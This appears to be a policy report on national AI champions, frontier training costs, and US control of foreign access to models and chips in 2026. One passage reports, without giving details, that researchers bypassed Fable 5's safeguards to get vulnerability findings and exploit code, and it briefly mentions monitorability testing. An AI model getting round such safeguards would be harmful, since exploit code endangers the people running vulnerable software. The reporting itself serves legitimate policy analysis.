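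A public team also protects a country if foreign developers stop releasing their weights. The Blair Institute's lab offers no such protection, because it relies on others to train the models it adapts. The Swiss have the data, the code and people who have trained a model from start to finish once, so they could continue without new foreign releases, though their successor models would probably still be well behind the frontier.

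Keeping that ability is fairly cheap insurance. On the rough figures above, the computing time for Apertus and its related projects was worth less than half of the £60 million that Britain added to its Sovereign AI Fund in October. A government could spend that much on a small training team and still use the best foreign open-weight model as its everyday fallback, reserving its own model for work it will not trust to a foreign developer.

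## What national champions have cost and achieved

So far, no national champion outside the United States and China has a model as good as the best American ones. The Swiss team behind Apertus never set out to match the leading labs, but most governments that back a champion hope for more. The champions' records otherwise vary widely. Mistral sells hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI a year, while Japan's Noetra has not yet released its main model.

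### Mistral

Mistral, France's national champion, is funded mostly with private money, much of it foreign. Arthur Mensch and two former Meta researchers founded the company in April 2023. Its latest funding round raised €3 billion and valued it at more than €21 billion, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. South Korea's Samsung Electronics led that round, and the Dutch company ASML led the one before. Other shareholders include Nvidia, several American venture capital firms and two public investors, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg.

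Its annualised revenue passed $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier. No other European model developer has come close to that figure. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company aims to reach $1 billion by the end of the year.

Mistral released the weights of its best model, Large 4, in October 2026. It trained the model on a cluster in France that draws 10 megawatts, which its head of science, Pierre Stock, called "a fraction of what all the competitors use" (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, puts the number of chips at 3,800.

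Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many developers' models, gave a preview of Large 4 a score of 38 on its general index. This put it behind models from four Chinese developers, according to Downing (2026) in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. On 27 October Artificial Analysis changed the index so that 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers. Large 4 fell to 25, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). The two versions of the index measure different things, so the lower score does not mean that Mistral's model had got worse. A dozen models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points each, which suggests that the older, public tests had overstated their ability. The finished Large 4 scores 26, tenth of the 23 models in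 the comparison that Maier cites.

Mistral does better at coding but still trails Anthropic. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, Mistral's Large 4 scores 41% and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9%. FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. Mistral reports 19.7% for Large 4, just ahead of 19.3% for a DeepSeek model, and Anthropic reports 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

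Mistral has caught up with Chinese open-weight models in one important field but remains far behind closed American models. That may be enough for a bank that has to run its model on its own machines, but not for a government that wants frontier capability.

### Renting out the chips

Until this year Mistral relied on cloud providers such as Microsoft and Google. In March it borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips, according to CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs*. It has since become a cloud provider, and in July Microsoft agreed to rent computing capacity from it. New Vision's *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* (2026) describes the deal as "multi-billion-dollar".

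In August Mistral began selling computing capacity it had not built. Customers commit money for about five years, with no early exit, and receive computing time when the data centres open. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, lists five main buyers, including ASML and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. Mistral can show the orders to its lenders, but they are weaker evidence of ordinary demand, because ASML is a large shareholder and the French state has its own reasons to want Mistral to succeed.

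Brookings treats Mistral's growing reliance on Nvidia's hardware and Microsoft's business as a sign of the pressure on any European champion that tries to stand alone. A kinder interpretation is that rent from data centres could cover the cost of training a model, which comes long before anyone pays to use it. Mistral released Large 4 after signing the Microsoft deal, so it has not given up on models. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) argues that the test will be whether the company can make its businesses support each other without taking on the constraints of all of them. Mistral cannot train its next model on chips it has rented to Microsoft, for example.

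Mistral hopes to have 200 megawatts of capacity in 2027 and one gigawatt by 2030. The 2030 target is about a fifth of what Leicht thinks a serious challenger needs.

### Aleph Alpha

Germany's champion, Aleph Alpha, gave up much sooner. The Heidelberg company announced a funding round of more than $500 million in November 2023, with backers including Bosch and the Schwarz Group, which owns Lidl. Only about €110 million of that was equity, and most of the rest was research funding and advance orders. The company's revenue that year was about €1 million.

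By September 2024 Aleph Alpha had stopped trying to compete on general models and was selling software that helps companies and public offices use AI, including other developers' models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that "just having a European LLM is not sufficient as a business model". (An LLM is a large language model.)

Cohere bought Aleph Alpha in 2026. Cohere is itself a national champion. In 2024 the Canadian government promised it up to C$240 million towards computing power, to be spent at a data centre run by an American company, CoreWeave. Cohere had also found more customers, with annualised revenue of about $240 million in 2025. As with Britain's loss of DeepMind, ownership moved abroad, but Canada is a friendlier home for the company than most countries, and there was far less of Aleph Alpha left for Germany to lose. Germany might also have done worse if ministers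 had kept the company going with guaranteed contracts.

### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea launched its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project in June 2025 to develop a domestic model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The government chose five teams, gave them access to chips and data, and planned to eliminate the weaker teams in rounds.

The teams had to build their models from scratch, starting with untrained weights. In January 2026 the science ministry removed Naver, the country's largest search company, because the part of its model that processes images used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. It removed another team, NC AI, because of its scores, and later gave a start-up, Motif, the chance to join. The rule had a sensible purpose, because a team that can only adapt Chinese models has not shown that it could carry on without them. But Naver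 had trained large language models before, and it lost its place over one component that it could presumably have replaced.

Another odd result followed in August, when the ministry cut the field from four teams to three. The scores below are from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). They are not comparable with Large 4's score of 26 because Artificial Analysis has since changed its index.

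| Team | Artificial Analysis index, August 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | Advanced |

The team with the best score lost because the index counted for only 25 points out of 100. Another set of tests counted for 15, expert judgement for 35 and users' opinions for 25. According to An (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, only four points separated first from last on the tests, and five on users' opinions. The ministry said Motif's model was technically world-class but less usable than the others. It also asked Artificial Analysis whether any team had tuned its model to the tests, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorising.

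Rewarding usability is reasonable for a model meant for public offices, but it fits less well with a contest whose stated goal was 95% of the leaders' performance. By autumn the government had doubts about that goal too. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards" (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Officials said AI had advanced faster than they expected, but Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, countered that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the project began.

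The three remaining teams will each get six months' use of chips that would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent. The ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. A separate frontier programme begins in March with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money, nearly 40 times the rental value of all three teams' chips. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won will go on 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion on training data, and that companies must match the state's investment. The chip budget comes to about $290,000 a chip, far more than the chips should cost, so it presumably includes buildings, electricity and other equipment.

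The new programme could make the old one pointless. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Bae replies that industry does not need a huge model for every job and that cost, speed and security also matter. He is probably right, but his point supports small specialised models, which a government can get more cheaply by adapting open ones.

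The contest has still produced several capable teams in little more than a year. The government also learned from it, early and at modest cost, that its first plan was too small.

### Japan, the Emirates and India

Japan is spending more and has no result yet. Noetra is a private company majority-owned by SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda, according to The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots*. The government programme funding its work has committed one trillion yen (roughly $6 billion), including 387.3 billion yen in the first year, according to IDC (2026). Nvidia will supply 27,500 Rubin chips for a 140-megawatt site (Nvidia, 2026). Tom's Hardware estimates the hardware cost at $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion.

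General rankings will not be a fair test of models for robots and factories. Noetra's backers will have little except intermediate versions to judge it by until its main model arrives, around 2030.

The United Arab Emirates had an early success that did not last. In May 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 40B, which topped the Hugging Face leaderboard for open models. Meta released Llama 2 two months later. The institute responded with Falcon 180B, which it trained for about seven million GPU hours on Amazon's cloud and which narrowly beat Llama 2 on the same leaderboard. It has since concentrated on much smaller models. A rich state can evidently fund a model that leads a ranking of open models, but it has to spend again every few months to keep that position.

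Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, developed a second Emirati family, K2, with the technology group G42. (Moonshot's Kimi K2 is unrelated.) The first K2 Think model, released in September 2025, was a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen. Three months later the university released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch and published with its data. South Korea's rules would have allowed K2-V2 but disqualified the first K2 Think.

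India's Sarvam has also both adapted a foreign model and trained its own, with less money. The Bengaluru start-up had raised $41 million from private investors by the end of 2023. Its first large model under the national programme, released in May 2025, was adapted from one of Mistral's. The government had just given it access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, with a subsidy of about $11 million. In February 2026 Sarvam presented models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch, with an emphasis on Indian languages. Both are at most a tenth the size of Large 4 and are clearly not frontier models. But India now has a team that can train a sizeable model, for less public money than Britain's fund could put into two companies.

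### Lumen Sovereign

Cosine is attempting something more ambitious with even less money. It had raised $8 million when it announced Lumen Sovereign in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*. Its allowance of 500,000 GPU hours on the Isambard supercomputer is also small, since Mistral's 3,800 chips would use that many hours in five and a half days.

Cosine gave itself until the end of 2026 to deploy the model, so it still had a few weeks in early December. Until outsiders have tested the finished model, the best evidence is the company's earlier work. Its coding models have done well in independent tests, and they handle old programming languages that banks and armed forces still use, such as COBOL and Ada. The banks and defence companies advising Cosine have signed memoranda that do not commit them to buying anything.

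Cosine has also given differing accounts of what it is building. In June the company promised a model built from scratch, but it has since described expanding an existing design and continuing its training. The second method makes more sense with 500,000 GPU hours. A customer worried about hidden behaviour would care a good deal about whose weights Cosine started from.

### Counting notable models

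Supporters of South Korea's approach often cite Epoch AI's count of notable models. Brookings, relying on the Korean science ministry, gives the 2025 totals as 59 from the United States, 35 from China and 8 from South Korea. The list also includes four Korean models from the first half of 2026. That is impressive for a country of about 52 million people.

Epoch AI can include a model because it beat the previous best result on a recognised test, attracted many citations or users, had historical importance, or cost a lot to train. Because cost is one of the criteria, a government can raise its country's total by paying for more large training runs, even if the results are mediocre. The count also gives the same weight to a model that leads the world and one that leads on a narrow test. Eight models could come from eight strong labs or from a few labs that release often.

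It is therefore a fair measure of how much serious model-building a country does, but it poorly reflects how close that country is to the frontier. South Korea's eight models did not help meet the 95% target.

### What a frontier model really costs

The figures that make a national champion look affordable usually cover only the final training run, when the developer has settled on a design and trains the model it will release. If Mistral trained Large 4 for three months on its 3,800 chips, the run would have used 8.2 million GPU hours, worth about $25 million at $3 an hour. Mistral has just raised €3 billion, more than a hundred times that amount, so it must need the money for other things.

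Experiments are the largest cost beyond the final training run. Before a lab commits to a design, it trains many smaller models to find out which data and methods work, and most of what it tries fails. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. About $2 billion went to running models for users and $5 billion to research and development, but the final training runs of the models it released cost less than $1 billion. If Mistral's spending had the same proportions, a $25 million final run would imply a compute bill of more than $170 million a year.

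Large training runs can also fail. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had carried out at least two large runs for the model it then called Orion, and that each fell short of its researchers' hopes. The newspaper put the computing cost of a six-month run at around half a billion dollars. A lab with OpenAI's income can absorb that, but a national champion with one public grant may not get a second attempt, which encourages it to choose a cautious design.

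Post-training has become a much bigger expense. Mistral spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning after it released the preview of Large 4, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench rose from 28% to 41%. DeepSeek reported in late 2025 that post-training for one of its models had used more than a tenth as much compute as pre-training, and xAI has said that Grok 4 used about equal amounts for each. A champion that budgets only for pre-training will probably produce a model that, like Apertus, is weak at maths and code.

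Epoch AI researchers studied four large models and found that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost, including shares given to employees. Governments tend to offer chips, which are easy to count and stay in the country. Paying researchers several million dollars a year is politically harder, but a team that loses its best people will waste some of the chips.

Serving users costs money too, and ties up chips that could train the next model, but it at least brings in revenue.

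### DeepSeek and Moonshot

China provides the best evidence that a country can manage with far less. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. The run took 2.8 million GPU hours, which DeepSeek valued at $5.6 million. V3 was close to the best American models of the time. R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, alarmed investors so much that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

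DeepSeek's report says the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments. The hedge fund that owns DeepSeek had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before Washington restricted them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, though DeepSeek has never confirmed this. When CNBC reported that Moonshot had trained Kimi K2 Thinking for $4.6 million, Moonshot replied that the number was not official and that the real cost was hard to calculate because so much of it was research and experiments.

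Even $1.6 billion is a tiny fraction of American spending, and less than half of what South Korea has set aside for its frontier programme. Moonshot has kept up since then. It released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and by early December the model led other open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. So a few billion dollars is apparently enough to build models some months behind the frontier, but other countries may also need whatever else the Chinese labs had.

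They did not have more chips. The table compares how many chips several developers have used or plan to use. Newer chips do much more work, so chip counts understate the size of the later projects.

| Developer | Nvidia chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, for V3 | 2,048 H800 | Used in 2024 |
| Mistral, for Large 4 | 3,800 Grace Blackwell | Used in 2026 |
| Sarvam | 4,096 H100 | Government allocation for six months |
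| South Korea's frontier programme | 10,000 Vera Rubin | Planned |
| Noetra | 27,500 Rubin | Planned |

Middle powers can mostly buy better chips than DeepSeek was allowed to, but Chatham House describes several advantages China has in other areas. China has a very large supply of trained engineers and pays some who studied abroad to come home. Cities such as Shenzhen offer AI professionals free housing or lower rents. China also has plentiful electricity and a huge domestic market, which gives developers users to learn from and eventually charge.

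France, Canada and the Gulf states can match China on energy. Britain, France and South Korea produce excellent researchers but lose many of them to American employers that pay more. Only India has a home market similar in size to China's, and it is much poorer. The EU has the customers and the wealth, but they are spread over 27 countries and two dozen languages.

Chinese labs have also learned from American models, sometimes without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. It is unclear how much this helped. If an allied country's champion did the same, it would embarrass the government, and the American labs could retaliate by cutting off accounts in that country. But any lab can learn from open-weight models,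 and in most cases this is legal.

The number of attempts may matter most. DeepSeek and Moonshot emerged from a field of dozens of Chinese developers. Several well-funded ones dropped out, including 01.AI, which stopped training very large models in early 2025. Counting only the successful companies' spending therefore underestimates what China paid for them. The survivors also publish much of their work, so each can build on the others' findings. A country that backs one company has only one attempt, and if DeepSeek's success was partly luck, copying its budget will usually produce something worse.

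Thrift helps a lab that already has good researchers and enough chips for experiments, but it does not replace either. Mistral used more and better chips for Large 4 than DeepSeek did for V3, and roughly matched Chinese labs in coding but not overall. LG's research co-head, Im Woo-hyung, said that small models alone could not close the gap with the big foreign companies (An and Seo, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*).

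### Plan Calcul and ICL

France has supported a national champion before, for similar reasons. In the mid-1960s the United States held up exports of supercomputers that French nuclear-weapons scientists wanted, and General Electric took over much of Bull, France's main computer maker. Charles de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, which merged several smaller firms into a company called CII and supported it with subsidies and public orders.

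CII sold some American designs under licence while it developed its own. In 1973 it joined Siemens and Philips in a European venture, Unidata, to take on IBM. Two years later a new French government abandoned the partners and merged CII with the partly American Honeywell-Bull. The plan's research institute survives as Inria, one of Europe's main centres of computer science.

Britain merged its leading computer makers into ICL in 1968, and the government took a stake of about 10%. Public bodies favoured ICL's machines for years. In 1981 the company nearly collapsed, and ministers guaranteed £200 million of its loans. ICL turned to Fujitsu for chip technology, and in 1990 Fujitsu bought 80% of the company.

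In a 1999 comparison of the American, European and Japanese computer industries, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Franco Malerba concluded that protecting national champions had failed to produce a European rival to IBM. Public orders kept the champions in business but did not make private customers want their products. Each champion also had a small home market, while IBM could spread the cost of a new machine over worldwide sales.

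Japan protected its computer makers too, but with better results. In *Computers Inc.* (1989), Marie Anchordoguy argued that the Japanese government succeeded partly because it kept several firms competing while helping them all with research and finance. This makes South Korea's contest look like a better approach than France's single champion, provided the South Korean government does not eliminate the best competitor.

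Public purchasing succeeded once in Britain, almost by accident. In 1981 the BBC wanted a good, cheap computer for schools and had no plan to compete with IBM. It chose Acorn, a small Cambridge company, to make one for its educational programmes. Acorn used the income to grow, and its engineers went on to design the first ARM processor, whose descendants now run nearly every smartphone.

The comparison with AI has limits. Mainframe customers kept their machines for years and found it painful to rewrite their software for another maker's, which protected IBM. AI customers can often switch models in days, so a champion that produces a better model could win business quickly, but could also lose it just as quickly.

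### The EU's gigafactories

The European Union is trying to help developers without choosing a single company to make its computers or models. It plans very large data centres, which it calls AI gigafactories, where European firms and researchers could train models. In February 2025 it said it aimed to raise €20 billion for them, as part of a plan to raise €200 billion for AI.

The Commission opened the tender on 30 July 2026 for up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion of public money, about half from the EU and the rest from member states. It hopes this will attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings notes that the public commitment fell over those 18 months. The full €30 billion, about $35 billion, is only 5% of the $700 billion or more that the five largest American spenders may invest in 2026.

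Seven sites would get about €4.3 billion ($5 billion) each. The hardware for Noetra's site might cost half that, so a gigafactory could be useful for training a model like Large 4. But each one would be small for a frontier lab, and a single lab could not easily combine all seven. Two or three larger sites would suit a European champion better, but member states are competing to host the data centres, and a government that contributes half the public money will expect one in its own country.

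## Whether foreign models and chips can be relied on

Europe's gigafactories and most of the national champions are years from maturity and may never reach it. Until then, most of the world will get its best AI from American companies, and the new projects will run on American-designed chips. On three occasions in 2026, foreign users or testers lost access to a leading American model or had to wait for it. Anthropic made the decision in April, and the US Commerce Department made it in June. In September, the White House and the labs were both involved.

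### April: a model for chosen partners

Anthropic decided not to sell Mythos Preview to the public. In the model's system card, the technical report published with it, Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities" and said a limited set of partners would use it for cyber defence. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, the companies among these partners maintain critical infrastructure. They could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers had anything similar.

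Governments also had to wait. PoliticsHome reported that Britain's was the only government besides that of the United States known to have direct access. AISI published its test results that month, while EU bodies were still waiting. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing a Mythos model only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web. ENISA received Mythos 5, although Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by then.

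The EU waited about five months longer than Britain, despite its greater legal powers. It could not yet enforce those powers in April, and they give it little control over a model that a lab shares with a few partners. Britain's AISI had experienced testers whom Anthropic already knew and wanted to use.

OpenAI then offered the European Commission access to one of its own models. Such competition gives a country some protection when one lab decides to withhold a model, but much less when the US government makes the decision, because it can give the same order to every American lab.

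### June: the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called unprecedented.

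Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Its other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which most customers had been using the week before.

The letter cited national security without giving details. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so the order did not keep this skill from anyone abroad.

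Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government had a better argument than the Amazon examples suggest. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, a broader bypass of the safeguards would have given any customer the hacking skills that Anthropic was reserving for trusted partners. Officials who had just seen one bypass had reason to wonder how many others existed. Anthropic replied that no lab can make safeguards perfect, and that recalling a model over one narrow flaw would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every lab that way. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process for doing so.

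British testers had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but British users got no exemption. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the US government consulted the British government before sending the letter.

### What it took to get the models back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

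When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, and these then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Foreign customers had to accept changes that a lab had worked out with a government they do not elect. The changes may have been good, but a country that relies on a foreign model has to expect such changes as well as the occasional cut-off.

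Anthropic also promised American agencies, as "designated government partners", expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will provide staff to help the agencies and computing power for their tests. It made no similar promise to foreign governments in that announcement.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Bove (2026) reports in Fortune that Lutnick described the aim as "alignment" with American interests. American law did not require a lab to get approval before releasing a model. Yet when Anthropic announced that the controls had ended, it was still discussing with the government when Mythos 5 could go back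 to its foreign partners.

### How export law reaches an online service

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Shipping a chip to France is an export, and so is sending a model's weights there. But a French customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, and in its older opinions the department did not count such remote use as an export.

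The June order restricted that use anyway. It was the first known time the United States had applied export controls to a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The firm warned that companies that had built Fable 5 into their products might also have to act. For example, if a bank's software automatically passes a foreign employee's request to a controlled model through an API, the bank may need to block that request.

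Export law also applies inside the United States. When a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to France, called a "deemed export". The ordinary rule exempts permanent residents and people with refugee status. Anthropic said the June order covered "any foreign national" and mentioned no exemptions.

The Commerce Department can act without publishing a rule, by writing to one company to say that a named product now needs a licence, as it did to Nvidia in August 2022 and again in April 2025. The letter takes effect immediately. The company is unlikely to win quickly in court, because the 2018 Act exempts most of these decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison. Unsurprisingly, Anthropic obeyed the same day while saying that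 the order was wrong.

The legal basis for controlling an online service is still less certain than the basis for controlling a chip. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to the remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that many members doubted that existing law covered such use. Anthropic negotiated with the government, and the controls ended with the question unresolved. This uncertainty gives foreign governments little protection, because a court could take months to rule.

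### September and October: who tests first

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times called this the first time a lab had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave the model to comparable American organisations, and its announcement said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations".

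By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September of that week, includes two evaluations by AISI, one of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and one of how easily people can monitor it. A Cabinet Office spokesperson cited these tests as evidence that AISI was still working closely with industry. At that stage, the handling of Mythos 5.1 could have been a single company's decision.

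By the end of September, American limits on foreign access to models looked more like policy. On 22 September, Donald Trump met Andy Burnham at the United Nations, and on the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both labs to keep new models from Britain's AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request covered the new releases. It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber security policy, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg on 25 September.

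A senior American official told Politico, as Stan reports, that the labs were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That could be true even though AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, because the Americans may have tested it earlier. But British officials seem to have been surprised by the request, so if the policy already existed, nobody had explained it to them clearly.

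The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous if attackers obtain it, and each extra organisation with access is another place from which it could leak. However, British banks and hospitals use much of the same software as American ones. When an American company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed it. Allies who learn about the danger late have less time to prepare.

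Others suspected different motives. British officials feared that American labs were becoming protectionist. The American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a reference to its regulation of online speech. Byrne does not speak for the White House, and no evidence links speech laws to the request. But his remark shows how easily access to AI could become part of an unrelated dispute.

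The US then reversed its position, and American developers could again give AISI early access, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that British testing would continue. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was "very confident" about testing the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

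The arrangement has held so far. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a chapter-by-chapter review of the system card, lists a section on AISI's testing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December, refers to a pre-release version of the model, so the testers did get it early. OpenAI has cooperated too. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December, the testers had versions of both models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. This is encouraging, but the record covers only two labs over two months.

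### The rules on chips

A country might build its own lab to avoid relying on foreign models, but the lab would still need chips, and the United States has a much firmer legal basis for controlling chips than models. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, but American export law still covers them because Nvidia and TSMC use American technology to design and make them.

The quickest way for Washington to stop a champion's supply would be to send Nvidia another letter. It could also add the champion's country to those that need a licence for advanced AI chips. Its 2022 and 2023 rules required licences for sales to China and several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not for sales to Britain, France, Japan or South Korea. Or it could put the company itself on the Entity List, a register of organisations that suppliers may not sell to without a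 licence.

The United States came closest to restricting friendly countries' access to AI in January 2025, when the Biden administration, in its last week, issued a rule that would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, with broad exceptions for 18 close allies. About 120 other countries would each have been limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips by 2027 unless they made special agreements. These included India, Switzerland and EU members such as Poland and Portugal, so the rule would have divided the EU's single market. The controls would also have covered the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with its main requirements.

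| Date | American measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of advanced AI chips | The new administration dropped it in May |
| April 2025 | Licences for Nvidia's H20 sales to China | Washington relented in July, then asked for 15% of the revenue |
| May 2025 | Agreements to supply the Emirates and Saudi Arabia | In November, Washington approved up to 35,000 leading Nvidia chips each for G42 and Humain |
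| September 2025 | Entity List limits extended to firms that listed companies own by half or more | Washington suspended the change for a year in November, after talks with China |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, for 25% of the revenue | The Commerce Department issued rules for case-by-case review in January 2026 |

Most of these reversals loosened the controls, even for China, and none of the measures that took effect stopped sales to a close ally. The American government wants other countries to buy American chips, so a British or French champion is likely to get them, but it cannot be sure on what terms. Washington has asked for a share of the revenue and for investment in return for permission. A large data centre takes a year or two to build, and the January 2025 rule was withdrawn after four months, so a government could easily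 approve a site under one set of rules and order its chips under another.

### What a lab changes

If Washington stopped all chip sales to France, Mistral could keep serving customers and training new models on the chips it had already installed, including the 3,800 that trained Large 4.

Mistral would also fall further behind each year, even as its models improved. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold each year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. After two years with the same chips, Mistral could build a model that would have taken about nine times as much compute at the start (3 × 3). The American labs would have the better methods too, and at least sixteen times as much compute as before (4 × 4).

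Chips also break. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia processors, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and problems with the processors caused more than half of them. Many failures need only a restart, but a lab that cannot buy spares will gradually lose capacity. The lab would also depend on Nvidia for updates to the software that runs the chips.

Switching suppliers would be difficult. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules, so a national champion that bought them might get into more trouble with the US government. It would also depend on China instead of the United States.

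Even so, a country with its own lab would have far more time to negotiate than the users of Fable 5 had in June. How much a government should pay for that time depends on how likely a similar event is.

### Accident or rationing?

There are good reasons to see the June order as an accident. It was prompted by a single report by Amazon researchers, at a time when the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" for refusing to provide a version of its model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The order also cut off American businesses, which gave Washington a strong reason to end it quickly. The White House withdrew the September request within weeks, after a friendly government lobbied against it. Cutting off access also works against the administration's aim of getting the world to buy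 American AI.

But the dispute with Anthropic can't explain everything, because Washington is also becoming more involved in how other labs release their models. OpenAI had to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, and the September request covered OpenAI as well. Google, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to American reviews before release. Two days before the Telegraph reported the October reversal, Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

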